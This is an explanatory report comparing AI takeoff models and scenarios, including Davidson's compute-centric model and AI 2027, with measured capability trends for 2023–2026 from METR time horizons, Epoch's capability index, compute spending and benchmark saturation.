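# AI Takeoff Models and Scenarios Compared with the Capability Record of 2023–2026

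## How does a takeoff model predict next year's benchmark scores?

A takeoff model is a quantitative model of how fast AI goes from partly automating AI research, or the economy, to far exceeding humans. This period is called "takeoff", and forecasts of its length range from a few months to a few decades. Readers mostly know these models for their endpoints, such as the year in which AI could replace a laboratory's whole research staff. The models also imply a path through the years before that, including next year, for quantities people already measure, such as benchmark scores, the size of training runs, company revenue and the speed of research.

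Takeoff models fall into three families. Compute-centric models treat computing power as the main driver of AI capability and estimate how fast it will grow. Growth models, which come from economics, add AI to the equations for national output as a new kind of worker or machine. Their near-term predictions concern output and investment more than test scores. Scenarios are dated narratives of one possible future. The best known is AI 2027, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. The families overlap. Compute-centric models use equations from growth economics, AI 2027 has numerical appendices, and the AI Futures Project later built a compute-centric model, the AI Futures Model.

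### From chips to test scores

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, laid out the chain from inputs to capabilities in full. It begins with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. If better algorithms let a laboratory train the same model with half the FLOP, its software efficiency has doubled, and for the purposes of the model this is as good as owning twice the chips. For the largest training run in the world:

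effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Because the three terms multiply, their growth rates add. Researchers increase the first, chip designers the second and investors the third. Counting human investment alone, Davidson expected effective compute to grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year, or roughly fivefold, and then by about 0.4 once the largest training run could no longer use a rising share of the world's AI chips.

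The model then converts effective compute into capability. Davidson measured capability as the share of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, that AI could readily perform. In the best-guess version, 10^32 effective FLOP is enough for 20% of tasks and 10^36 for all of them, a gap of four orders of magnitude. The evidence for the size of that gap is thin. It includes the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early language models about 300-fold apart in training compute, and the relation between brain size and intelligence in people and chimpanzees. Davidson considered anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

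More capable AI then automates more work. If AI takes over half the tasks in a research process, the human researchers can concentrate on the other half and get through twice as much of it. Cheap AI labour on the automated half raises output further, though the human half limits the gain. Davidson's formula puts the combined boost between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³ for an automated share x, so automating half the tasks multiplies research output by two to eight. The extra research improves software and chips, so effective compute grows faster and AI automates more tasks, which speeds up research again. In Davidson's best-guess run, going from 20% to 100% of tasks automated took about 5 years, compared with about 12 without this feedback.

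The research group Epoch AI wrote the code for this model. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the model's website, where a user can enter the parameters and see the resulting curves. The website also summarises 10,000 runs with randomly drawn parameters. Across such runs, the median crossing time was about 3 years, and a tenth of the times were under 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.

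This chain doesn't include any particular benchmark. To forecast a score, the modeller has to add a conversion rate between effective compute and that score. This rate can only be estimated from past AI systems. Suppose an index such as Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has risen by 10 points for each order of magnitude of effective compute. If chips, spending and algorithms are on course to add 0.7 orders of magnitude by next December, the forecast is a gain of 7 points, plus whatever the feedback loop adds by then. A good forecast therefore needs sound projections of the inputs and a conversion rate that holds for one more year.

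The conversion rate is often the weaker of the two. The AI Futures Model originally used time horizons to set the effective compute needed for its main milestone, the Automated Coder. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that an AI completes with a stated reliability. The Automated Coder milestone is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists problems with this method. Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite time horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about whether the trend is superexponential, meaning that each doubling takes less effective compute than the one before, and the predicted date depends heavily on the answer.

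### The law of software progress

Chips and spending are fairly easy to project a year ahead. Software efficiency is harder, and it is also where AI research feeds back most directly on itself. Most models describe it with some version of one equation:

growth rate of S = c · R^λ · S^(−β)

S is software efficiency, R is research input per year and c is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) is usually below 1 because a larger field duplicates more work, so twice the researchers produce less than twice the progress. The exponent β (beta) represents ideas getting harder to find, which means each further percentage gain takes more research as the software improves.

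Suppose research input grows at a steady rate n, as it would if laboratories hired at a constant pace. Software can then improve at a steady rate g only if the right-hand side of the equation stays constant, which means that the growth of R^λ exactly cancels the shrinking of S^(−β). That gives λn = βg, or

g = (λ/β) · n

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. Under steady growth, cumulative research input also rises at rate n, so r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Davidson fitted an r of about 1.25 to historical data and expected cumulative spending to grow by 25% a year. At those values, software efficiency would grow by about 31% a year in the near term and double roughly every 2.2 years, even without a takeoff.

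The same equation implies that a one-time boost to research speeds up software progress only temporarily, and that the boost must keep growing to sustain the faster pace. If AI tools double research input this year and then stop improving, software progress immediately speeds up (by about half if λ is 0.6), then gradually returns to its old rate because the easy improvements run out sooner.

Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each doubling of software efficiency allows twice as many AI researchers to run on the same hardware, so R grows in proportion to S. Put S in place of R, and the law becomes

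growth rate of S = c · S^(λ − β)

The growth rate rises as software improves only if λ is larger than β, meaning r is above 1. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.5 and each doubling of software efficiency takes about 13% less time than the last, so progress is twice as fast after five doublings. If β is 0.8 instead, r is 0.75 and each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last, so progress is half as fast after five doublings. If r is exactly 1, software grows at a constant exponential rate. Much of the dispute over whether AI research could become self-accelerating is about whether r is above or below 1, and estimates fall on both sides.

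### Why computing power limits what researchers can add

AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas, which the derivation left out. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes researchers and compute as inputs that each limit how useful the other can be. Researchers need compute to find out which ideas work, and they supply the experiments worth running on it. If ten researchers share a cluster that can run ten experiments a week, adding ninety equally skilled colleagues would produce ten times as many ideas, but the group could still test only ten a week. It would progress faster by picking better ideas, designing smaller tests and reading the results more closely, but the gain would be much less than tenfold.

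A common way to put numbers on this is the formula in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay about an AI model that the company Anthropic announced in April 2026:

speed of software progress = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Economists call this form Cobb–Douglas. Increasing both labour and compute tenfold multiplies speed by ten, while increasing labour alone tenfold multiplies it by about 3.5. The exponents are judgement calls, and the essay treats 0.7 and 0.3, either way round, as somewhat plausible. Davidson used a different form, constant elasticity of substitution (CES), in which a shortage of one input can cap the speed. Past some point, adding researchers contributes almost nothing without more chips.

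The limit also raises the threshold for runaway progress. If labour has an exponent of 0.55 and the stock of chips is fixed, doubling software efficiency no longer doubles research input, and growth accelerates only if 0.55 × r exceeds 1, which requires r above about 1.8. The threshold falls again if better software also makes each experiment cheaper to run. In practice, the stock of chips also grows. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, a group that evaluates advanced AI systems, assumes that compute triples every year. With the same exponents, this raises research input by a factor of about 1.6 a year, even without any help from AI.

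### Four speedups

Claims that AI makes research "twice as fast" can refer to at least four different quantities. The table lists them with values from one worked example.

| Quantity | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coding uplift | How much faster programmers work with AI help | 8 |
| Labour uplift | How much AI help multiplies the work of the whole research staff | 2.8 |
| Speed of software progress | How much faster algorithms improve | 1.8 |
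| AI-attributable acceleration | How much faster overall capability improves because of AI help | 1.5 |

Kwa's example starts with Anthropic's figure that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and AI helps with nothing else, the Cobb–Douglas form gives a labour uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.8. The uplift is less than eight because thinking, writing and meetings still take as long as before. A researcher who kept the same mix of work would gain less. In a ten-hour day, five hours of coding would shrink to under 40 minutes and the other five hours would stay, so the same work would go 1.8 times as fast. The higher figure assumes that people rearrange their work to take advantage of faster coding.

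Accounting for experiment compute lowers the multiplier from 2.8 to 2.8^0.55, so software progress runs 1.8 times as fast as before. Redwood Research estimates that about two-thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and one-third from larger training runs, which AI help for researchers does little to speed up in the short run. Overall AI progress therefore runs about 1.5 times as fast as before (two-thirds of 1.8, plus one-third).

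This descending order is usual but not guaranteed. An AI that helped more with choosing experiments than with writing code would push labour uplift above coding uplift. The starting figure is also uncertain, because lines of code are a poor measure of work. AI tends to write longer code, and people use it to produce things they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Allowing for these effects, Kwa arrived at a central estimate of about 2.5 for labour uplift. METR (2026) had the same difficulty in a survey of AI users and asked separately about speed uplift and value uplift, because someone who does many minor tasks very quickly gains much speed but little value.

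Redwood Research defines a fourfold labour uplift as one where the company would be indifferent between its AI tools and a staff who, without AI, each did four hours of work in every hour. That is worth far more than quadrupling the staff, because a larger staff has to divide the work and coordinate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, likens the uplift to a bubble in which researchers live through several days for each day outside.

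Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at which AI doubles the overall pace of progress. Estimates of the labour uplift needed for a doubling depend partly on which kind of progress is counted. Kwa put it at about 3.5 for doubling the speed of software progress alone. Redwood Research also counts training compute and arrives at about 5.3. Cotra gives labour and compute equal weight and gets four to nine, then raises the estimate to perhaps ten because the remaining ideas are harder to find after some months of faster progress.

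The newest evidence concerns the last row of the table. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, METR estimated that capability at Anthropic was improving about twice as fast as it had historically, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have been surprising. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot retrace the reasoning. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted the estimate into a 1.7-fold acceleration attributable to AI. With Redwood Research's constants, that corresponds to a labour uplift of about 3.7-fold. A 1.7-fold labour uplift would speed up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.2.

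"Attributable" is ambiguous here. Tadepalli points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more chips for experiments. If that extra compute counts as a separate cause, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. Both accounts use the same measured doubling but differ on what would have happened without the AI.

### What a scenario's date means

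A scenario also has to be set in particular years. Despite its title, AI 2027 was published by a team that thought superhuman AI would more likely than not arrive after 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the median date of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, and others on the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. They kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's single most likely year and because changing it would have been inconvenient. The same post suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

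The most likely year and the median differ when a forecast has a long tail on one side. Forecasts of AI's arrival have a long tail of later dates because AI cannot arrive in the past but can be delayed almost without limit. If a forecaster gives 5% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 12% to 2029 and spreads the other 48% thinly over later decades, the most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. Eli Lifland's August 2026 forecast for the Automated Coder has a similar tail, with the 10th percentile at June 2027, the median at January 2030 and the 90th percentile at October 2070.

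Somewhat slower progress than AI 2027 describes is therefore roughly what its authors expected, and is only weak evidence against them. They have since come to expect faster progress. In November 2026, after METR's assessment, they all forecast that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. At that milestone, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

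A scenario's details should be taken less literally than its date. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explained that a story built from the most likely event at each step comes out too calm. If a drastic event has a 3% chance of happening each month, it probably won't happen in any given month, but the odds are about two in three that it happens at least once in three years. *AI 2027* therefore includes some specific events that its writers thought improbable. The forecasts behind the story also influenced it to different degrees. The compute forecasts came early and went into the narrative more or less directly, while the timeline and takeoff forecasts came late, when moving the plot by a year would have meant rewriting much of it.

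### Right about next year, wrong about takeoff

A takeoff model can forecast benchmark scores well for several years and still be badly wrong about what follows, because the parameters that govern takeoff have hardly any effect at first. In Davidson's automation formula, when AI does 5% of research tasks, it boosts research by a factor of 1.05 to 1.17, depending on how severely the remaining human tasks slow progress. Few benchmarks could detect the difference. At 75%, the range is 4 to 64. Until automation reaches such levels, scores rise mainly because companies buy chips and hire people, so a model that projects those two things correctly will forecast scores well whatever its assumptions about feedback.

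Data from a period of steady growth in research input similarly cannot determine both exponents in the software law, because only the ratio of λ to β matters during that period. For example, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 fit the same history as well as λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2, since both pairs give r = 1.5. After full automation, the difference between the exponents matters instead. Software efficiency must then double five times to double the pace of progress with the first pair, and ten times with the second.

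In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead of the AI Futures Project judged that reality was moving at about 70% to 90% of the speed in AI 2027. Three separate ways of estimating when the Automated Coder would arrive, based on time horizons, coding uplift and revenue, gave similar answers. Yet even the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November, the level they later inferred from METR's assessment.

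## What did AI capabilities actually do between 2023 and 2026?

METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's ECI both track the best AI models through most of this period, and they show the same broad pattern. The frontier, meaning the most capable public models at any given time, hardly advanced in 2023. Progress sped up during 2024 and then continued at a steady pace until the summer of 2026. In Epoch AI's latest scores, the two records set that autumn are above the earlier trend line. The time horizons are little help in judging those records, because METR's tasks had become too easy to measure the best models well by that spring.

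### How METR turns task results into hours

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. For most of them METR paid skilled professionals to do the work and averaged the times of those who finished. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the chance of success at each task length. One way to write it is

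chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a human expert needs for a task, h is the 50% time horizon (the value of t at which the chance of success is one half), and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is shorter, and is a quarter of h when k = 1.

A two-hour horizon means that an AI agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Their success rate varies between tasks of similar length. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always solved about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for people new to the project, such as freelancers, and an experienced employee would often need less time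 for the same job.

### The doubling time and its revisions

In March 2025, METR first estimated that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, it released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. For models released since 2023, it was 131 days, compared with 165 on the old tasks, and for those released since 2024, it was 89 days, compared with 109. The choice of period greatly affects the implied annual growth, since a 196-day doubling time multiplies the horizon by 3.6 each year, a 131-day one by about 7 and an 89-day one by about 17.

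Part of the apparent speedup came from the new tasks, which lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, making the trend between them steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. A change of test suite could therefore explain a forecast missing the measured doubling time by a fifth. In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in its regularisation, which keeps the fitted curve from following noise too closely. The January figures predate that correction.

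The measurements are weakest for long tasks. METR had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the others. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the newsletter Understanding AI gives METR's confidence interval as 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, a gap of 3.7 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it also warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In mid-August, Mythos Preview was still the newest model on METR's page, and METR listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without an estimate.

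Critics had found problems with shorter horizons too. *How to game the METR plot* objects to drawing large conclusions about AI timelines from just 14 samples, and shows how the curve can fit the data poorly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon was 59 minutes because its failure on every two-to-four-hour task pulled the whole curve down. Such faults can easily distort the estimate for a single model, but they are much too small to explain the 90-fold rise in horizon from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

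Horizon length also depends on the kind of work. METR (2026) reports similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, partly because the models perceive screens poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was only about two minutes. METR also found roughly exponential growth in other fields, so the growth trend generalizes better than the horizon lengths do.

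### How Epoch AI combines benchmarks

A single benchmark covers only a limited range of ability, so the ECI draws on 59 of them to score 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Each benchmark gets its own logistic curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the steepness of the curve. Epoch AI estimates all of these together, so it can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models link the benchmarks that were used. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. It leaves out any model with fewer than four benchmark results.

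Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.22. A model with a capability of 140 would score 50%, one at 150 would score 90% and one at 160 would score about 99%. The first ten-point gain in capability adds 40 percentage points and the next adds only 9, so distinguishing between more capable models requires harder benchmarks.

The ECI shares some faults with the benchmarks it combines. Developers can train for particular benchmarks and may publish only their flattering results, though Epoch AI partly offsets the selective reporting by running tests itself. The spacing of the scale also depends on the curve used to build it, so equal gains in points may not be equal gains in usefulness. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. Linear growth in the ECI can therefore describe the same progress as exponential growth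 in the time horizon.

### A step up, then a straight line

Epoch AI fitted straight lines to the scores, as of the start of September 2026, of models that set a record on release. Among models without a reasoning feature, scores rose about 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, scores have risen about 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first one in September 2024.

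Three entries in Epoch AI's data are enough to check the higher figure. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6, and 329 days later GPT-5 scored 150.0, a gain of 13.4 points, or 14.8 a year. Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 after another 306 days, a gain of 12.5 points, or 14.9 a year. The fitted rate is slightly lower because it uses all 13 record-setting reasoning models. Either way, the public frontier showed no further acceleration up to June 2026. Reasoning models also started from a higher level. When o1-mini came out, their trend line was already 4.7 points above the older one, equal to about nine months of progress at the older pace.

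The start of the speedup is less clear. In an earlier analysis of data going back to December 2021, Epoch AI put the change in April 2024, when the rate rose from about 8 to about 15 points a year. That was five months before the first reasoning models, so they may not be the whole explanation. In the same analysis, Epoch AI found that growth in METR's horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. The September 2026 fit can't settle the date, because Epoch AI sorted the models into two groups by hand before fitting the lines.

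In another report, Epoch AI found the speedup in three of four measures. The exception was an index built from WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent training has not focused on that kind of setting, which may explain the difference, but the benchmark also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models. Companies train reasoning models heavily on problems with checkable answers, and most benchmarks use such problems, so the speedup in general ability may have been smaller than the ECI implies.

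The table compares the two series. The horizons are METR's January 2026 estimates, with confidence intervals in brackets, except that Claude Opus 4.6 has only the later interval. The last two ECI scores come from Epoch AI's November figures.

| Release | Model | ECI | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9 min) |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 | – |
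| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 128.8 | 5 min (3–10 min) |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | – |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.8 | 1.0 h (0.5–1.8 h) |
| April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | 2.0 h (1.2–3.4 h) |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 3.6 h (2.0–8.0 h) |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 5.3 h (2.8–12 h) |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | (5–66 h) |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | – |
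| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 169 | – |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | – |

Both columns show little progress in 2023. Claude 3 Opus came out almost a year after GPT-4 and scored only 0.3 points higher. METR's time-horizon estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 was 3.6 minutes, almost the same as for the original.

ECI points convert only roughly into time horizons. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the ECI rose by 23.8 points while the horizon doubled 6.5 times, or 3.7 points per doubling rather than 5. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 24 points above GPT-5, so its horizon would be between about 100 and 340 hours, depending on which rate applies. METR's tasks can't test horizons that long, and better tasks may not arrive soon. In the discussion of *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, one commenter thought METR might well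 be able to tell whether next year's AI makes people ten times as productive, but not whether its horizon exceeds 200 hours.

### Did the line bend in autumn 2026?

No public model beat Claude Fable 5 between June and mid-August. Claude Opus 5 came closest with a score of 161.6, while the trend line rose to 164.5. The best public model was then slightly below the trend line, but still inside Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval.

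GPT-6 Astra ended the pause in early September. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave its score as 166, almost exactly on the trend, but by November Epoch AI's figure was 169. That three-point difference raises the frontier's estimated gain since Fable 5 from about 15 points a year, the same as before, to about 28.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that it achieved a record score of 174. That is at the upper edge of the interval from Epoch AI's trend, which gives 168 for that week, with a range of 164 to 174. The frontier rose by 11.5 points in the five months after Fable 5, an annual rate of about 27 points, compared with about 19 points a year when measured from GPT-5.

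Epoch AI also switched to a Bayesian scoring method in early November, which gives better-justified uncertainty ranges. The switch moved scores for models stronger than GPT-4 by only about a point on average. However, Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, identified a weakness that matters most for the newest models. A logistic curve never reaches 100%, so the modeller must replace a perfect score with a slightly lower one. In the example above, replacing it with 99% would put the model 21 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.9% would put it 31 points above. Other benchmarks dilute the effect in the full index, but the strongest models have the most near-perfect scores.

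Bogaart and colleagues describe the Fable 5.2 result as just one data point. The trend may have steepened, which would fit METR's November estimate that the pace at Anthropic had doubled. An unusually strong release could also score this high on an unchanged trend, since about one new record in twenty should land above the interval by chance. The public scores follow a straight line up to June 2026 and may have bent upward since then.

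### Chips and spending

Growth in computing power slowed over the same years. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the amount of AI computing capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

Total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year covered by Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, because it also depends on memory and communication between chips, which arithmetic speed doesn't measure. A forecast of "compute growth" can therefore look right or wrong depending on whether it refers to arithmetic speed or the capacity to run agents.

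The leading companies increased their compute spending faster than the global supply of chips grew. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, or close to $40 billion at an annual rate. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Companies now seldom disclose the size of their largest training runs, and total spending is only a rough guide to it because the total also covers experiments and serving customers. If serving customers takes up a growing share of the chips, training compute grows more slowly than spending.

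Capability sped up just as the growth of new computing capacity fell, but this doesn't show that computing power matters less than modellers thought. Chips bought during the 2023 surge took time to install and were then used to train the models of the following years. A company whose budget grows fourfold can also increase its computing power faster than the world total for a while by taking a larger share of it. The relationship between compute and benchmark scores did change around 2024, so anyone who had estimated it from earlier models would have predicted too little progress, even with a perfect forecast of chips.

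### Benchmarks that have run out

Epoch AI observes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score close to the maximum. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, shows how quickly this can happen. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4, the hardest part, as recently as early 2026. GPT-5.5 later reached about 75% and Claude Fable 5 reached 88%. In September, OpenAI announced a score of 98% in *GPT-6 Astra*, along with 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Fable 5 scored 87% on the easier tiers of FrontierMath, so those have little room left too.

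Top scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an AI has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions, rose from near zero to nearly 100% in less than seven months. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark, every frontier system scored below 1%, including Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.5%. OpenAI later reported 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, but that result required the company's own software, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). With the benchmark's standard software, used for every company's models, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. A forecast for ARC-AGI-3 that does not specify the software could therefore be off by 37 points for reasons unrelated to the model.

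A saturated benchmark can still show whether a forecaster correctly predicted when it would saturate, but not how fast models have improved since. FrontierMath can therefore no longer distinguish between forecasts of fast and slow progress, and METR's current tasks lost most of their usefulness for this once models' time horizons passed 16 hours.

Tests of whole jobs leave more room for scores to rise. The Remote Labor Index gives AI systems complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, when Claude Fable 5 led. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, although GPT-5.5 has the higher ECI. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own staff. None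 of the six, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. Such tests could help distinguish between the forecasts for 2027, but they are too new to show whether the pace of progress changed in 2024.

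## How have the compute-centric forecasts of 2023 and 2024 held up?

Davidson underestimated how fast effective compute would grow after 2023, mainly because algorithms improved much faster than his report assumed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the same reasoning with far fewer parameters in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), and came much closer. Both forecasts also depend on how much effective compute full automation takes, which nobody has measured.

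### What the Full Takeoff Model assumes

Davidson's simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, centers on three production functions, which are equations that calculate output from inputs such as workers and machines. They cover ordinary goods and services, chip research, and software research, according to Epoch AI's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*. At each time step, the program calculates how much automation the effective compute allows and how much that automation speeds up research. It then starts the next step with better chips, better software and more money.

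Some work needs machinery, which neither people nor AI can replace. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AI workers with no extra machinery would raise world output only about sixfold and speed up chip research about a hundredfold. In software research, the equivalent of machinery is computing power for experiments.

The length of takeoff depends most on the training compute needed for full automation, and next on how much more compute it takes to automate 100% of tasks than 20%. The estimate of 10^36 FLOP for full automation assumes 2020 algorithms and comes from biological anchors, Ajeya Cotra's framework for estimating AI's training needs partly from the amount of computation in the human brain.

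The best guess for the gap, four orders of magnitude, is a compromise between arguments for a wider gap and arguments for a narrower one. If training requires the AI to think for ten seconds per example on easy tasks and a month per example on hard ones, the gap would be more than five orders of magnitude. But automating part of a job often means reorganising the rest, and an AI good enough to make this worthwhile may be nearly good enough to do the whole job, which would make the gap smaller. A wider gap brings full automation forward if the 10^36 figure is held fixed, because AI starts to help with research earlier.

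With these best guesses, AI could automate all cognitive tasks by 2044. Across the runs with random parameters, the median date was 2043. The website's guide gives 2045 for its version of the model, with a median crossing of 3.6 years instead of about 3. Davidson also ran a more aggressive set with a median requirement of about 10^31 FLOP, which moved the median date to late 2033 and cut the crossing to 1.7 years.

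### Algorithms beat the forecast

The model includes a "wake-up", when investors and governments realize how much AI is worth. Davidson set it at the point where AI could readily automate 6% of tasks, which the default run reaches around 2034. After that, world spending on AI chips doubles every three years, and the share of those chips used in the largest training run also grows quickly. The first row of the table has a range because Davidson says both that this share triples each year and that it grows at a rate of 72%, which compounds to about twofold a year.

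The middle column uses the model's growth rates from just after wake-up. These make the model look more accurate than it is, because its default run has slower growth in 2023–2026. The record for the first four rows comes from Epoch AI's trend estimates as of early 2025.

| Quantity | Full Takeoff Model | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 2.6- to 3.7-fold a year | About 2.5-fold a year |
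| FLOP per dollar | 1.3-fold a year, rising slowly | 1.35- to 1.6-fold a year |
| Software efficiency | 1.4-fold a year | About 3-fold a year |
| Effective compute of the largest run | 5-fold a year | About 12-fold a year |
| World AI computing capacity | 1.6-fold a year | 2.6-fold in the latest year |
| Share of AI research automated | Under 5% in 2023, little changed by 2026 | Perhaps 26% to 73% at Anthropic in 2026 |

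Davidson's model expected investors to increase AI spending faster after "wake-up", the point at which AI could automate 6% of tasks. Spending matched the model's wake-up rates about a decade early. Davidson estimated that AI could automate less than 1% of tasks in 2023, so investors increased spending before AI reached the 6% threshold.

Software accounts for most of the error. Effective compute grew by about 1.1 orders of magnitude a year, compared with 0.7 in the model, and faster algorithmic progress explains more than 0.3 of that roughly 0.4 gap. Davidson knew that his assumption about algorithms was cautious. Most measurements in particular fields showed algorithmic efficiency doubling every one to two years, but he followed the biological anchors report in assuming that progress towards fully general AI had been slower, with a doubling every two and a half years. He added that a more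 aggressive assumption would bring full automation forward by two to five years.

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, one of the report's reviewers gave another reason to expect faster software progress. The reviewer cited tests in which the advantage of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, over an older design, the LSTM, grew with scale. If a transformer uses k times a small baseline amount of compute, an LSTM needs k^1.18 times the baseline to match it, so the transformer's advantage is about fivefold at 10,000 times the baseline and twelvefold at a million times. Effective compute treats a better algorithm as worth the same multiple of compute at every scale. The reviewer calculated that, for one advance of this kind, this method would underestimate the gain from scaling from 10^24 to 10^36 FLOP by a factor of about 150. The threefold yearly average combines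 gains at many scales, so it doesn't show whether this happened.

In Davidson's model, software progress speeds up sharply before full automation. The median software doubling time across his random runs is 2.9 years a decade before full automation, 1.2 years two years before it, and 0.2 years one year before it. Software that improves threefold a year doubles in under eight months, which would put full automation between one and two years away. But world output still takes about two decades to double, which matches the model ten years before full automation. The simplest explanation is that Davidson set the initial rate of software progress too low, so its present speed is weak evidence of how close takeoff is.

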